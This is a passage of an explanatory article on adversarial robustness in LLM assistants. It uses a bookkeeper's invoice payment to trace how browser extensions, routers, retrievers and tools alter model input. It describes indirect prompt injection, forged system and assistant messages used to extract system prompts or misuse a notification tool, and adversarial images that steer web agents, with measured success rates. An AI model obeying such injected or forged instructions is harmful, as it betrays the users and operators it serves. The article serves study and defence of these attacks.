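# Adversarial robustness when tools between the user and the model change the input

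## How a request reaches a model

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone deliberately tampers with its input. In an AI assistant, that input is rarely just what the user typed. It passes through other software, such as browser extensions, the assistant's own application, search systems, file converters, forwarding services and tools, before it reaches the large language model (LLM) that generates the assistant's text. Any component that handles the input between the user and the model is an intermediary, and most intermediaries add, drop or rewrite something. A hidden edit is a change to the model's input, whether one digit or ten pages, that the user does not see.

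Most hidden edits are harmless, and assistants would be far less useful without them. But the intermediaries that make these edits also create a security problem, because an attacker can change the input by controlling one of them or by planting content in the material that passes through it.

A bookkeeper who receives a PDF invoice from a supplier might open an AI assistant in her browser, attach the file, and ask the assistant to check the invoice and prepare the payment. Her one-sentence request is about a dozen words long, but the model may receive several thousand words in total.

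### The browser and the application

The user's sentence and file start out in a web page. A browser extension with permission to read and change that page, such as a grammar checker, can alter the sentence before the page sends it. The user sees the text box but not the network request that leaves her computer, though the two normally match.

The request arrives at the application, the software that runs the assistant. The application adds other material to it to assemble the context, which is the whole sequence of text, and sometimes images, that the model receives for one response. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the assistant. In this case the developer might have written that the assistant works for an accounts department, that it may draft payments but not release them, and that any sum above €10,000 needs a second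 approver. The application then adds the earlier conversation, because an LLM on its own retains nothing between responses. It may leave out some of that history. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ChatGPT cuts long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

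The application sends a list of messages, each with a role that indicates its source. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the firm that built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from other programs. What most people call the system prompt is a developer message in this scheme. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the tool messages. They may not know that developer or system messages exist, and developers may not know about the system messages that OpenAI inserts.

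Roles don't reliably show who wrote a piece of text, because the application assigns them. OpenAI describes the user role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data we want to provide ...", so an application may well put the text of the supplier's invoice in a user message, as if the bookkeeper had written it. Developers can also send assistant messages that the model never generated.

### The converter and the retriever

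A PDF is a set of instructions for drawing a page, but a language model needs text or an image. The ingestion layer, the software that turns files, pages and images into a form the model can receive, converts the invoice into a run of characters, a picture of each page, or both. This step preserves the supplier's name, the total and the bank account number, but often loses the layout. The bookkeeper can open the PDF in a viewer, but few products show her the extracted text, which can differ from what she sees there.

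To check the invoice, the assistant also needs the original order. It can get this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds documents that match a question and adds them to the context before the model answers. In a common version, the system has already cut the company's orders, contracts and policies into short passages and converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. When a request comes in, the retriever converts it to an embedding too, picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's, and passes them on.

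The retriever takes a query and returns a handful of passages. The query may not be the bookkeeper's own sentence, since the application or the model may have written a better one. She might see a citation in the final answer, but she usually will not see the retrieved passages or the ones that narrowly missed selection, even though which passages are selected can determine whether the invoice appears to match the order.

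### The router

The application can now send the context directly to the company that runs the model, but many applications send it through a router, a service that can read and change requests before forwarding them to one or more model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for using one: a router keeps the access keys in one place, picks cheaper models where it can, switches provider when one fails, and gives the developer a single address in place of several incompatible ones.

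*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router handles a request. The application sends the request with a credential that the router issued. The router checks the credential, chooses a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then relays the response as it streams back and counts the tokens for billing. Encryption protects each connection separately, so even a router working normally holds the full plaintext of the prompt, the response and all the tool data while it handles the request.

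A trustworthy router forwards what it receives unchanged. The bookkeeper does not see this step and probably does not know it exists. The application can see little more, because everything it gets back has already passed through the router.

### The tools

The model can only produce text, so it relies on the surrounding software to carry out actions such as looking up an order or drafting a payment. The context includes tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and when to use it. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a request in a fixed format that contains the tool's name and the values to use. Generation then stops, and the application runs the tool and adds the returned data, called the tool output, to the context as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer context.

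For the invoice, the first call might retrieve the supplier's record from the accounting system, and a second might create a draft payment with a payee, an account number and an amount. The accumulated context passes through the router again each time the model runs. A system that works in this loop is an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps state over several turns, plans, and changes its environment through tools or other agents. The ability to change the environment makes security more pressing, because a wrong draft payment can cost money, while a wrong summary of an invoice is a nuisance.

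Developers used to write a separate connection for every tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The July 2026 version divides the work between hosts, clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the AI application. It creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server, and the servers supply the tools, data and prompt templates. A company's accounting system and its email might be on separate servers run by different firms.

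The clients maintain security boundaries between servers by keeping their connections separate. But the host combines the text that the servers supply into one context, where a description from the email server can appear a few lines from the output of the accounting server.

At the end, the bookkeeper reads a short message saying that the invoice matches the order and a draft payment awaits approval. If she compares the account number in the draft with the one on the PDF, she will catch a number that changed after she uploaded the file, but not one that was already wrong on the PDF.

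### One sequence of tokens

Software converts the list of labelled messages into a single sequence of tokens, and the model receives this sequence instead of the list. A token is a unit the size of a word or a piece of a word.

OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the formatting guide for its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows the string produced for a question about the weather. The string starts with the system message, followed by the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, the user's question, the model's own reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends, and a short header names its role. These tokens are numbers too; the one that opens a message is 200006. In the invoice case, a single string would hold the second-approver rule, the bookkeeper's sentence, everything the converter extracted from the supplier's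 PDF, and the retrieved order.

Model developers rank the roles. In the gpt-oss format, the order from highest to lowest is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The *Model Spec* is stricter about tool outputs and quoted text, which have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. An assistant that followed this rule would treat the total from the invoice as information and ignore any command in the same file. OpenAI trains its models to behave this way, but acknowledged in the same document that its production models did not yet fully do so.

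Only training makes the ranking hold inside the model. In ordinary software, a permission check is a separate piece of code that refuses a forbidden request whatever the request contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts LLMs with databases. A database distinguishes commands from values, so a programmer can use a parameterised query, and the engine will then never run a customer's input as a command. An LLM has no such distinction to build on, since "there is only ever 'next token'". The role markers are part of the text from which the model predicts, and although it has learned to give them weight, it can give them too little.

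The weight a model gives to role tags can be partly measured. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put the users' words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. On average, the classifier gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and "tool" never more than 20%. It would have answered "tool" nearly always if only the tag mattered, so the models were still representing text that sounded like a user as user text.

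The four models in that test all have open weights and between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues left larger ones to future work. The test also measured activations, which may not predict behaviour. The same paper has some behavioural evidence, but it is mixed. When a web page contained a plain fake command to leak a file, one model in the trial obeyed in 26% of attempts and the others in at most 2%. The models therefore resisted the command much better than the classifier results would suggest. But across 1,000 attempts with varied wording around a fixed command, success rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models resist attacks that resemble ones from training and do not reliably track where text came from. If they are right, low failure rates on familiar attacks are weak evidence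 of how models will handle unfamiliar ones.

### Who attacks whom

Several kinds of attack exploit a model's input, and writers do not always use the names consistently. The attacks are easiest to tell apart by who carries them out and whose interests they harm.

| Attack | Attacker | Target | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Anyone who can alter an input | The model's reading of that input | A fraudster retouches a scanned invoice so that the model misreads the total |
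| Jailbreak | The user | The provider's rules | The bookkeeper seeks help with forging an invoice, which the provider forbids |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's instructions | The bookkeeper tries to talk the assistant out of the second-approver rule |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user, or the system acting for the user | The supplier hides an instruction in the PDF to pay a different account |

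The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and early work mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in outside content that the system later reads. They argued that retrieving outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, so someone with no access to the system can steer it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. In one case, invisible text on a web page affected the assistant in the browser's sidebar.

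The paper also classified the ways an attacker can deliver malicious text. The attacker can leave it where a search will find it, email it to the victim, or trick a user into pasting it. The possible harms included data theft, fraud, false summaries, and text that spreads itself from one mailbox to the next. The demonstrations were qualitative, so they showed that the attack worked on real products but not how often.

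The attacker's identity is a better test of whether an attack is direct or indirect than the message role. If the bookkeeper pastes a paragraph from the supplier's website into the chat and it contains a planted command, the command arrives in a user message, but the attack is indirect because she is still the victim. Usage of "prompt injection" also varies. Greshake and colleagues apply the term to users who get round a model's content restrictions, which many others would call jailbreaking.

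Hidden edits are a wider class than indirect prompt injection, because an edit can cause harm without giving the model an instruction. When the bookkeeper asks for a payment, the assistant takes the account number from the PDF. If a fraudster has changed that number, even a model that ignores every command in outside text would draft the wrong payment. A careful application should label the supplier's text as outside content. But a malicious extension rewrites the bookkeeper's own sentence before the application assigns any role, so the altered sentence reaches the model as a user message.

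## Why hidden edits need not be small

Research on adversarial examples developed around an attacker who makes a model misread an ordinary image by changing it so slightly that a person would see no difference. Most of the field's definitions, benchmarks and defences assume a small change. A malicious extension or dishonest supplier can make hidden edits of any size, so how much of that work applies to them depends on why researchers limited the size of the change.

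### The perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a classifier mislabel an image. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images.

Later papers turned this finding into a standard problem, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write out formally. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, and *L* a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the following:

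maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and its limit ε is the perturbation budget. A common measure is the largest change to any single value in the image. Each pixel normally has three colour values between 0 and 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range.

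Researchers used the budget, a limit on how much an attack may change the input, as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Attacks within the budget seemed sneaky and therefore dangerous. The budget also kept the correct answer fixed. A photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat after a small enough change, so researchers can score a model on millions of altered images without relabeling them.

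Even this narrow problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, to compare models trained to resist such changes. The models correctly label 82% to 94% of untouched images, but only 27% to 64% under attack at 8/255.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues thought the standard problem had little to do with security. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped set it up, and according to their 2018 paper, he and his co-authors had meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. The paper sorts attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they can submit.

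| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Published example | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody could detect | None found in 2018 | A fraudster alters a genuine scan, and it looks identical beside the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops a boxing match to get it past a copyright detector | The scan is visibly grainy but clearly the same invoice |
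| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor in disguise walks past guards and a face-recognition camera | The fraudster invents an invoice that looks genuine |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | A spammer sends any email that still delivers the advertisement | Any file will do if it asks for payment to the fraudster's account |
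| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition | A router replaces the whole request |

The standard problem is closest to indistinguishable perturbation, the only category for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but they can usually manage without it. For example, many papers imagined someone making invisible changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car would miss it, but a vandal could knock the sign over, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

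The usual measures of an edit's size are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it counts as a large change under any of these measures. Robustness to edits within the budget may also give no protection against edits outside it. One defence for recognising handwritten digits had, at the time, survived every attack within its budget. When Gilmer and colleagues repainted the background around the digits, leaving them legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six tries.

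Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied in *AdVersarial* with a case where they consider the small-change assumption "entirely appropriate". Some ad-blockers use a classifier to spot advertisements on the rendered page. An ad network trying to get past one has to show a particular client's advert, so it can't keep trying new adverts until one gets through, and it doesn't want the reader to notice anything odd. It can also download the ad-blocker and study the classifier at leisure. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual classifiers they attacked.

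This is a good counterexample, but it depends on an unusual combination of conditions. A person must look at the same picture that the classifier receives, and the attacker must be unable to swap it for a different one.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that a system should be robust to a change whether or not a person could see it. He points out that nobody can police every input to a system that runs at scale, in response to the usual objection that somebody would notice a visible change and report it. A face-verification service, for example, would defeat its own purpose if a person had to check each of its millions of images. Borji proposes a wider definition that doesn't limit the distance between the original input *x* and the altered input *x′*. Under this definition, *x′* is adversarial if the right answer stays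 the same but the model gets it wrong. Formally, *g*(*x′*) = *g*(*x*) but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *g*(*x*), where *f* is the model's answer and *g* is the true answer as experts would judge it.

Borji seems right about this, but his definition still assumes, as the budget does, that the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Hidden edits can change it. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice, the new number is the correct reading of the altered invoice, so Borji's definition would not count the resulting payment as an adversarial example. To count it as a failure, we have to compare the output with what the user's original request and the genuine invoice called for.

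Defences are harder to develop and compare without a limit on the size of edits. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the lack of progress in securing language models, point out that the limit let researchers compare defences numerically, and that the more principled defences relied on it. Some of these guaranteed mathematically that no change within the limit could alter the answer. Resistance to small changes was necessary for security but not sufficient, though researchers could at least measure it. Rando and colleagues describe prompt injection as unbounded, and they see little hope of principled defences where nobody can bound the attack.

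### When nobody sees the input

Researchers limited the size of hidden edits because a person would notice larger ones. That reason no longer applies when an intermediary makes or carries the edit, because no person sees the final input.

The claim that nobody sees the input needs the most checking, and it helps to write the path from the first section as a chain of functions. Let *u* be the sentence the bookkeeper types and *d* the PDF she attaches. The browser extension applies *E* to her sentence, the converter applies *K* to the file, the application *A* combines the results with everything else it adds, the router applies *R*, and the model *M* produces the answer:

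answer = *M*( *R*( *A*( *E*(*u*), *K*(*d*) ) ) )

A real system follows this path several times, once for each tool call, but a single pass is enough here. The bookkeeper normally sees only *u* and the answer. If she opens the PDF, she also sees *V*(*d*), the picture that her viewer draws. So the claim holds for the context as a whole, although she does see some of what goes into it.

In the standard problem, the attacker adds δ directly to the input of *M*. On this path, the attacker usually replaces a function with one of their choosing or selects *d* instead. A malicious extension replaces *E*, a compromised router replaces *R*, and the dishonest supplier selects *d* without changing any function. Limiting the change at one point also does little to limit the change further along. If an extension alters one word of a question, the retriever may return a different set of passages, and the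 model then receives several hundred different words.

Text also has no close equivalent of the 8/255 limit on colour changes, because a word can't change by 3%; it is either the same word or a different one. If an extension adds seven words to the bookkeeper's twelve-word request, the request grows by more than half, and seven words are enough for a complete second instruction. Yet the same addition is well under 1% of a context of several thousand words. Changing one digit of an account number is about the smallest edit that text allows, and it changes who gets the money. The size of a text edit is therefore a poor guide to its harm as well as its visibility. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025), which studies attackers who sit between the user and the model, drops the requirement that the altered question stay close to the original.

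Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a paper that systematises research on adversarial images, offer a more general way to express what the attacker has to get past. They borrow the idea of a distinguisher from cryptography. A distinguisher *D* examines an input and outputs 1 if it judges the input adversarial and 0 if it judges it benign. The quantity of interest is the gap between how often it flags each kind:

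ζ = | Pr[*D* flags an adversarial input] − Pr[*D* flags a benign input] |

If ζ is zero, the adversarial inputs are indistinguishable. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider this requirement too strict for practical use, so they also define a looser notion of stealth, in which ζ need only shrink about as fast as log(*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the total number of inputs. They call the distinguisher human-like, meaning that its abilities match those of a person or any real system people have built. On this view, the perturbation budget is one of many rough approximations of a distinguisher.

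The definition was written for image classifiers, but it applies well to hidden edits. *D* is meant to represent whatever detection the attacked system actually has. If nobody and nothing inspects the context, *D* always outputs 0. Both probabilities are then zero, so the gap between them is zero, and ten inserted pages count as indistinguishable from none. If a filter does inspect the context, *D* is that filter, and the attacker needs an edit that the filter classifies as normal, whether or not a person would.

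### What still limits the attacker

An attacker with no size limit still has to produce an answer that the user will accept. If the draft payment were for ten times the invoice total, the bookkeeper would probably stop. She is less likely to spot a different account number in the usual format. For the same reason, Fastowski and colleagues add text to a question instead of replacing it, so that the answer still sounds like the model. This requirement protects users only to the extent that they can check the answer, and people often ask an assistant because they would rather not do the checking themselves.

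The edit also has to survive later processing. Text that an extension adds passes through the application, which may shorten a long conversation, and then through the router. An image may be shrunk or compressed on the way, which can seriously disrupt an attack that relies on exact pixel values. A router's edits go through less processing because the router acts last, just before the model provider.

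Automated screening can bring back something like a size limit. A filter may flag a request that suddenly doubles in length or contains characters people rarely type, so the attacker has to keep the edit short or ordinary enough to pass. But a filter checks only what passes through it, so one that checks the user's message when it reaches the application will miss anything the router adds later.

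Access is probably the tightest limit on most attackers, because someone has to install the extension, choose the router or open the file. Some attackers also get much better access than others. Whoever runs the router can read the whole context and tailor the edit to it, while the supplier controls only one PDF, can't see the developer's instructions, and has to guess what the assistant will do with the file.

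### Images that people do see

A web agent is an assistant that operates a browser, and many work from screenshots. Web agents are a good test of the argument because people and models often look at the same thing. A shopper can see the product photos on a page as well as the agent can, so if an edit has to be small anywhere, it should have to be small here.

Fairly small changes can do damage. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control only one picture on a page, such as a product thumbnail. They prepared the altered picture in advance with full access to the model and the agent's code, then tested it on 2,250 tasks in which the agent, without the attack, had succeeded and picked a different item. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the agent clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases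 on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack.

An attacker who has to make less visible edits succeeds somewhat less often. On the retail tasks, the attack success rate was 98.9% at a budget of 32/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 73.2% at 8/255. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) warns that even budgets below 4/255 are not safe, at least when the attacker has full access to the model.

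People often miss changes of this size, even when they are looking for them. In a study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew that some of the images had been altered flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. A shopper who isn't looking for changes would presumably flag fewer. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) finds that changes at 8/255 are about as noticeable, by one standard measure of perceived difference, as cropping two pixels and resizing. A careful viewer can still see some of them.

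These attacks are also fragile in ways that text is not. When Han and colleagues compressed the images as ordinary JPEGs, success fell from 91.9% to 75.2%. Strong random noise cut it to 45.7%, but the agent then completed only 58.5% of its normal tasks. Altered images worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one they were made for, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. All the models that Han and colleagues attacked have open weights, and most date from 2023 or 2024, so the headline figure is weak evidence of how well an attacker without access to a current commercial model's internals would do against it.

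Even this attacker probably does not need a perturbation budget. In Gilmer's strictest category, the attacker is given an image and the result has to match it. But a merchant chooses the product photo, and shoppers have no original to compare it with, so it only has to look plausible, which makes it a non-suspicious input. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which the website is trustworthy and the attacker controls only an advert or a product image on it. An image generator produces a natural-looking picture that steers the agent's next action, and the attack then further alters the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice changes. As in Han and colleagues' work, the attacker has full access to an open-weight model.

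On phones, users can miss even a large change to the screen. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, studied apps whose publisher wants to mislead an agent that operates the phone. They placed a decoy button under the cutout for the front camera, where the hardware partly covers it but a screenshot still includes it. They also wrote misleading text in a colour only 12 steps from the background. The text would fit within a budget of 16/255 and the button would exceed almost any budget, but users missed both for reasons unrelated to the size of the pixel change.

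An agent that relied only on screenshots tapped the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Li and colleagues then showed the faint text to 195 people, 186 in a screenshot and nine in the running app. None noticed it unprompted, and 37% of the screenshot group still couldn't see it after the researchers told them where to look.

When people see the same image as the model, the attacker has to keep it from looking strange to them, which makes attacks less successful. This strictly limits the size of the edit only when somebody could compare the image with an original, as in the ad-blocker case. If the agent is shopping while its user does something else, nobody is looking at the page.

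### Three ways to reach the model

The chain of functions also separates three situations that call for different defences.

In one case, the component itself is hostile because the attacker has replaced *E* or *R*, as with a malicious extension or a compromised router. The bookkeeper's sentence and the supplier's PDF may both be innocent, so examining them would not reveal the attack. The application would need to check whether the component passed on what it received, but it may have no independent copy to compare against.

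In another case, a component that works as its developer intended passes on hostile content. For example, a supplier's PDF may contain an instruction, a retriever may return a document that somebody planted, or a shopping site may display a photo that a merchant altered. Proving that the retriever is genuine and unmodified would not help, because a genuine retriever also fetches planted documents.

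In the last and least obvious situation, an honest component's own conversion brings out the hostile content. The attacker chooses a file *d* that looks harmless to anyone who inspects it, but *K*(*d*) does not. For example, shrinking an image can reveal a picture that nobody can see at full size. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (2026) studies a version with structured data. The attacker supplies a configuration file with extra numeric fields, and the system's own trusted software, which the attacker never touches, turns those numbers into a readable report for the model.

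The paper does not claim that commercial products use the exact conversion it tested. It also counts an attack as successful whenever a target string appears in the output, even if the model quoted it while refusing, which is a generous standard. Even so, a filter that looks for malicious text in the original file finds only numbers, and in some cases the converted report doesn't look malicious either.

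The difference between carried content and converted content can be subtle. White text on a white page is invisible in *V*(*d*), but the file contains it as text, so a scan could find it before conversion. With the numeric fields, the text doesn't exist until the converter has run, so an earlier check will pass the file.

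## Extensions, plugins and routers that alter the request

A hostile, compromised or badly built intermediary can change what the model receives even when the user's request and every attached document are harmless. Some researchers have added text to users' questions, as a browser extension could, and measured how often the answers went wrong. Others have examined the plugins that run chatbots on ordinary websites, or bought access to routers and checked what the routers returned.

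### Text added to a question

Fastowski and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one component between the user and the model. The attacker sees the question and can add text before or after it, but has no access to the model's internals and never handles the answer, which returns by a separate route. Many real intermediaries are in this position because they process only the input.

The added text was one of three kinds: an instruction to answer incorrectly, a false statement about the subject of the question, or an unrelated statement. A false statement might, for example, credit the wrong scientist with a discovery. The unrelated statements were included to test whether irrelevant text was enough to disrupt the model's answer.

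The 3,000 questions came from three standard question-answering collections, and the models had to answer from memory in one to three words. For each of seven models, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly without the added text, then asked each one ten times with it. On average, the instruction produced a wrong answer in about 55% of cases, the false statement in 43% and the irrelevant statement in 26%. Some of that 26% may be ordinary variation, because the researchers selected the questions with randomness switched off and ran the attacks with it on.

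The averages combine very different results from individual models. When the added text was an instruction to answer incorrectly, GPT-4o-mini did so in 85% of cases and the larger GPT-4o in about 42%. The false statement misled GPT-4o 17% of the time and Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini about 70%.

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to mislead in this way, and their results give this some support. When they softened the instruction to ask for an alternative answer instead of a wrong one, the average success rate fell from 55% to about 26%, and GPT-4o-mini went from the most vulnerable model to an unremarkable one. But GPT-4o, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, followed the blunt instruction half as often as GPT-4o-mini, so instruction-following can't be the whole explanation.

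It isn't clear that a model should resist the instruction. A user writing a quiz might want a wrong answer, and nothing in the context shows that an extension added the sentence to the user's message. The false statement is a fairer test, because a model that knows the right answer can correct it. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. A newer model may know more facts and be harder to fool with a false statement, but knowing more gives it no reason to ignore a request that seems to come from its user.

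The same paper proposes detecting such attacks by measuring how uncertain the model was while generating its answer. At each step, a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and these tend to be more spread out when added text has misled it. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers on three measures of this spread. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attacked answer as more suspicious than a random normal one; guessing scores 50%. Classifiers trained to detect one known kind of added text averaged 95% for the instruction, 87% for the false statement and 89% for the irrelevant one. A classifier that had to detect all three kinds averaged only 59%.

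The 59% is the more relevant figure because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect. The higher figures may also overstate how well the classifiers detect attacks. The researchers had discarded the questions that the models got wrong, so all the normal answers in the test were correct, and a classifier could score well partly by recognising wrong answers, whatever caused them.

### Browser extensions

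A browser extension can easily make this kind of edit. Its content script, the part that runs inside the web page, can read and change the page's text and forms (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025, *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*). The script can also change the reply that the page displays, which makes a real extension more powerful than the attacker in Fastowski's tests.

Google tightened its rules for Chrome extensions in Manifest V3, the current version, which bans code that an extension downloads after installation and restricts live interception of network traffic. Neither rule stops a content script from altering the text in a form before the page sends it.

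Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 Chrome extensions released between January and mid-September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found that 154 of these, just under 3%, were malicious and previously unreported. Adding 187 from earlier public reports brought the total to 341 malicious extensions, of which 29 posed as generative-AI tools. Several used the names of ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. The researchers manually reviewed only the extensions that their automated signals flagged, so they may have missed others.

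The main harms they describe are theft of sensitive data and redirection of users to sites the attacker controls. They also list "prompt hijacking" among the techniques. As a real case of hostile extensions, Fastowski and colleagues cite a March 2026 Microsoft report on AI assistant extensions that harvested people's chat histories. These cases are good evidence that hostile extensions reach people who use AI tools and take what they type, but weaker evidence of how often an extension quietly rewrites a prompt and then sends it on to the real assistant. An extension that can read the text box through a content script can generally write to it too, so if rewriting is rarely reported, that is probably because attackers find other attacks more profitable.

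Checking an extension at installation gives limited protection, because extensions update themselves. Seetharam and colleagues describe how The Great Suspender, a popular and legitimate extension, passed to a new developer and then received an update with malicious code. In 2024, attackers tricked extension developers into giving up their accounts and used those accounts to send malicious updates to existing users. The bookkeeper's grammar checker could come under someone else's control in the same way, without any visible change in her browser.

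### Chatbots that accept forged conversations

Some intermediaries are carelessly built rather than malicious. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that let owners of small websites add a customer-service chatbot without building one. It found the plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the public web, and on 17,474 by April 2025. The sites included shops, universities, local governments and a few international airports.

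Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent the history back with every new message. The plugins did not check that the history was genuine, so a visitor could edit the request to include replies the chatbot had never given. Seven of the eight also accepted invented system messages. The administrators' dashboards showed no sign of the forgery.

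Kaya and colleagues tried this on 300 live websites that used the most common plugin, aiming only to get each chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. A forged system message worked on 56% and a forged assistant message on 55%, and at least one of the two worked on 73%.

They then built a copy of such a chatbot, a sales agent for water bottles, and tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacker wanted the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, to write computer code, or to misuse a notification tool by posting the attacker's link in a channel that the whole company reads. Each model had ten attempts at each combination of aim, role and system prompt. These are the average attack success rates when the system prompt told the chatbot to stick to its job:

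| Attacker's aim | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | Ordinary user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Write code | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 40% | 67% | 38% |

The system column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others accept a single system message at the start.

The first two rows show how much forging a role helps an attacker. Developers train models to put system messages above user messages, using examples in which the model refuses a user's attempt to override the system message. Forging the history moves the attacker's words from the user role to the system role, which the model is trained to obey. Kaya and colleagues point out that this can take a change of one token, from "user" to "system". They describe the result as a distribution shift, meaning a situation that the model's training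 did not cover.

A model that obeys a forged system message can be seen as behaving as its developers intended, since it cannot check whether the message's label is true. On this view, training a model to respect roles more strictly could make it more resistant to ordinary users but more vulnerable to forged roles. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern. It never misused the notification tool when the instruction came in a user message, but did so every time when the same instruction came in a forged assistant message.

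Roles offered little protection in some cases. All three Google models misused the tool in every trial, even when the instruction came from an ordinary user. Adding an explicit ban on coding to the system prompt cut the success of forged system messages from 62% to 24% on the coding task, but success on the notification task rose from 40% to 60%. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the tool's own instructions with specific rules against misuse, attack success fell by 40% to 75%. These rates are rough because each setting had only ten trials, and the newest models tested came out in the first half of 2025.

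Fifteen of the plugins have a second weakness. They can collect all the visible text on the owner's website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it, and this includes comments and reviews that visitors wrote. Kaya and colleagues asked the chatbots on 100 randomly chosen online shops about existing customer reviews, and 13 repeated details from them. This shows that visitors' text reaches the model, which is most of what an attacker needs, but the researchers planted no text of their own, so the test doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

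Seven plugins then place the collected text in a system message, which gives a stranger's review the same authority as the owner's instructions. In the laboratory copy, the researchers planted a review that tried to make the chatbot search for a competitor's products and show the results to the customer. They tested it both in a tool message, the role meant for outside data, and appended to the system prompt. With a lax system prompt, the attack succeeded in 13% of trials in the tool message and 41% in the system prompt. The difference was largest for some of the more capable models, which follow additional system instructions more readily. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attack succeeded in one trial out of ten with the tool role and nine out of ten with the system prompt.

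Plugin developers can prevent forged histories by storing the conversation on their own server, or by signing each message so that the server can detect ones it did not produce. Kaya and colleagues told the affected developers in October 2024, and the company behind the most common plugin moved the history to its server by December. The developer of another popular plugin replied that some customers' workflows depend on modifying messages, and only added a warning in the log. Neither had acted on the scraping problem when the paper appeared. For that problem, the researchers propose using a language model to find the parts of a page that hold visitors' text, so that the owner can exclude them. On 30 pages from ten shops, this method found the right parts with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

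### Changes to requests and changes to responses

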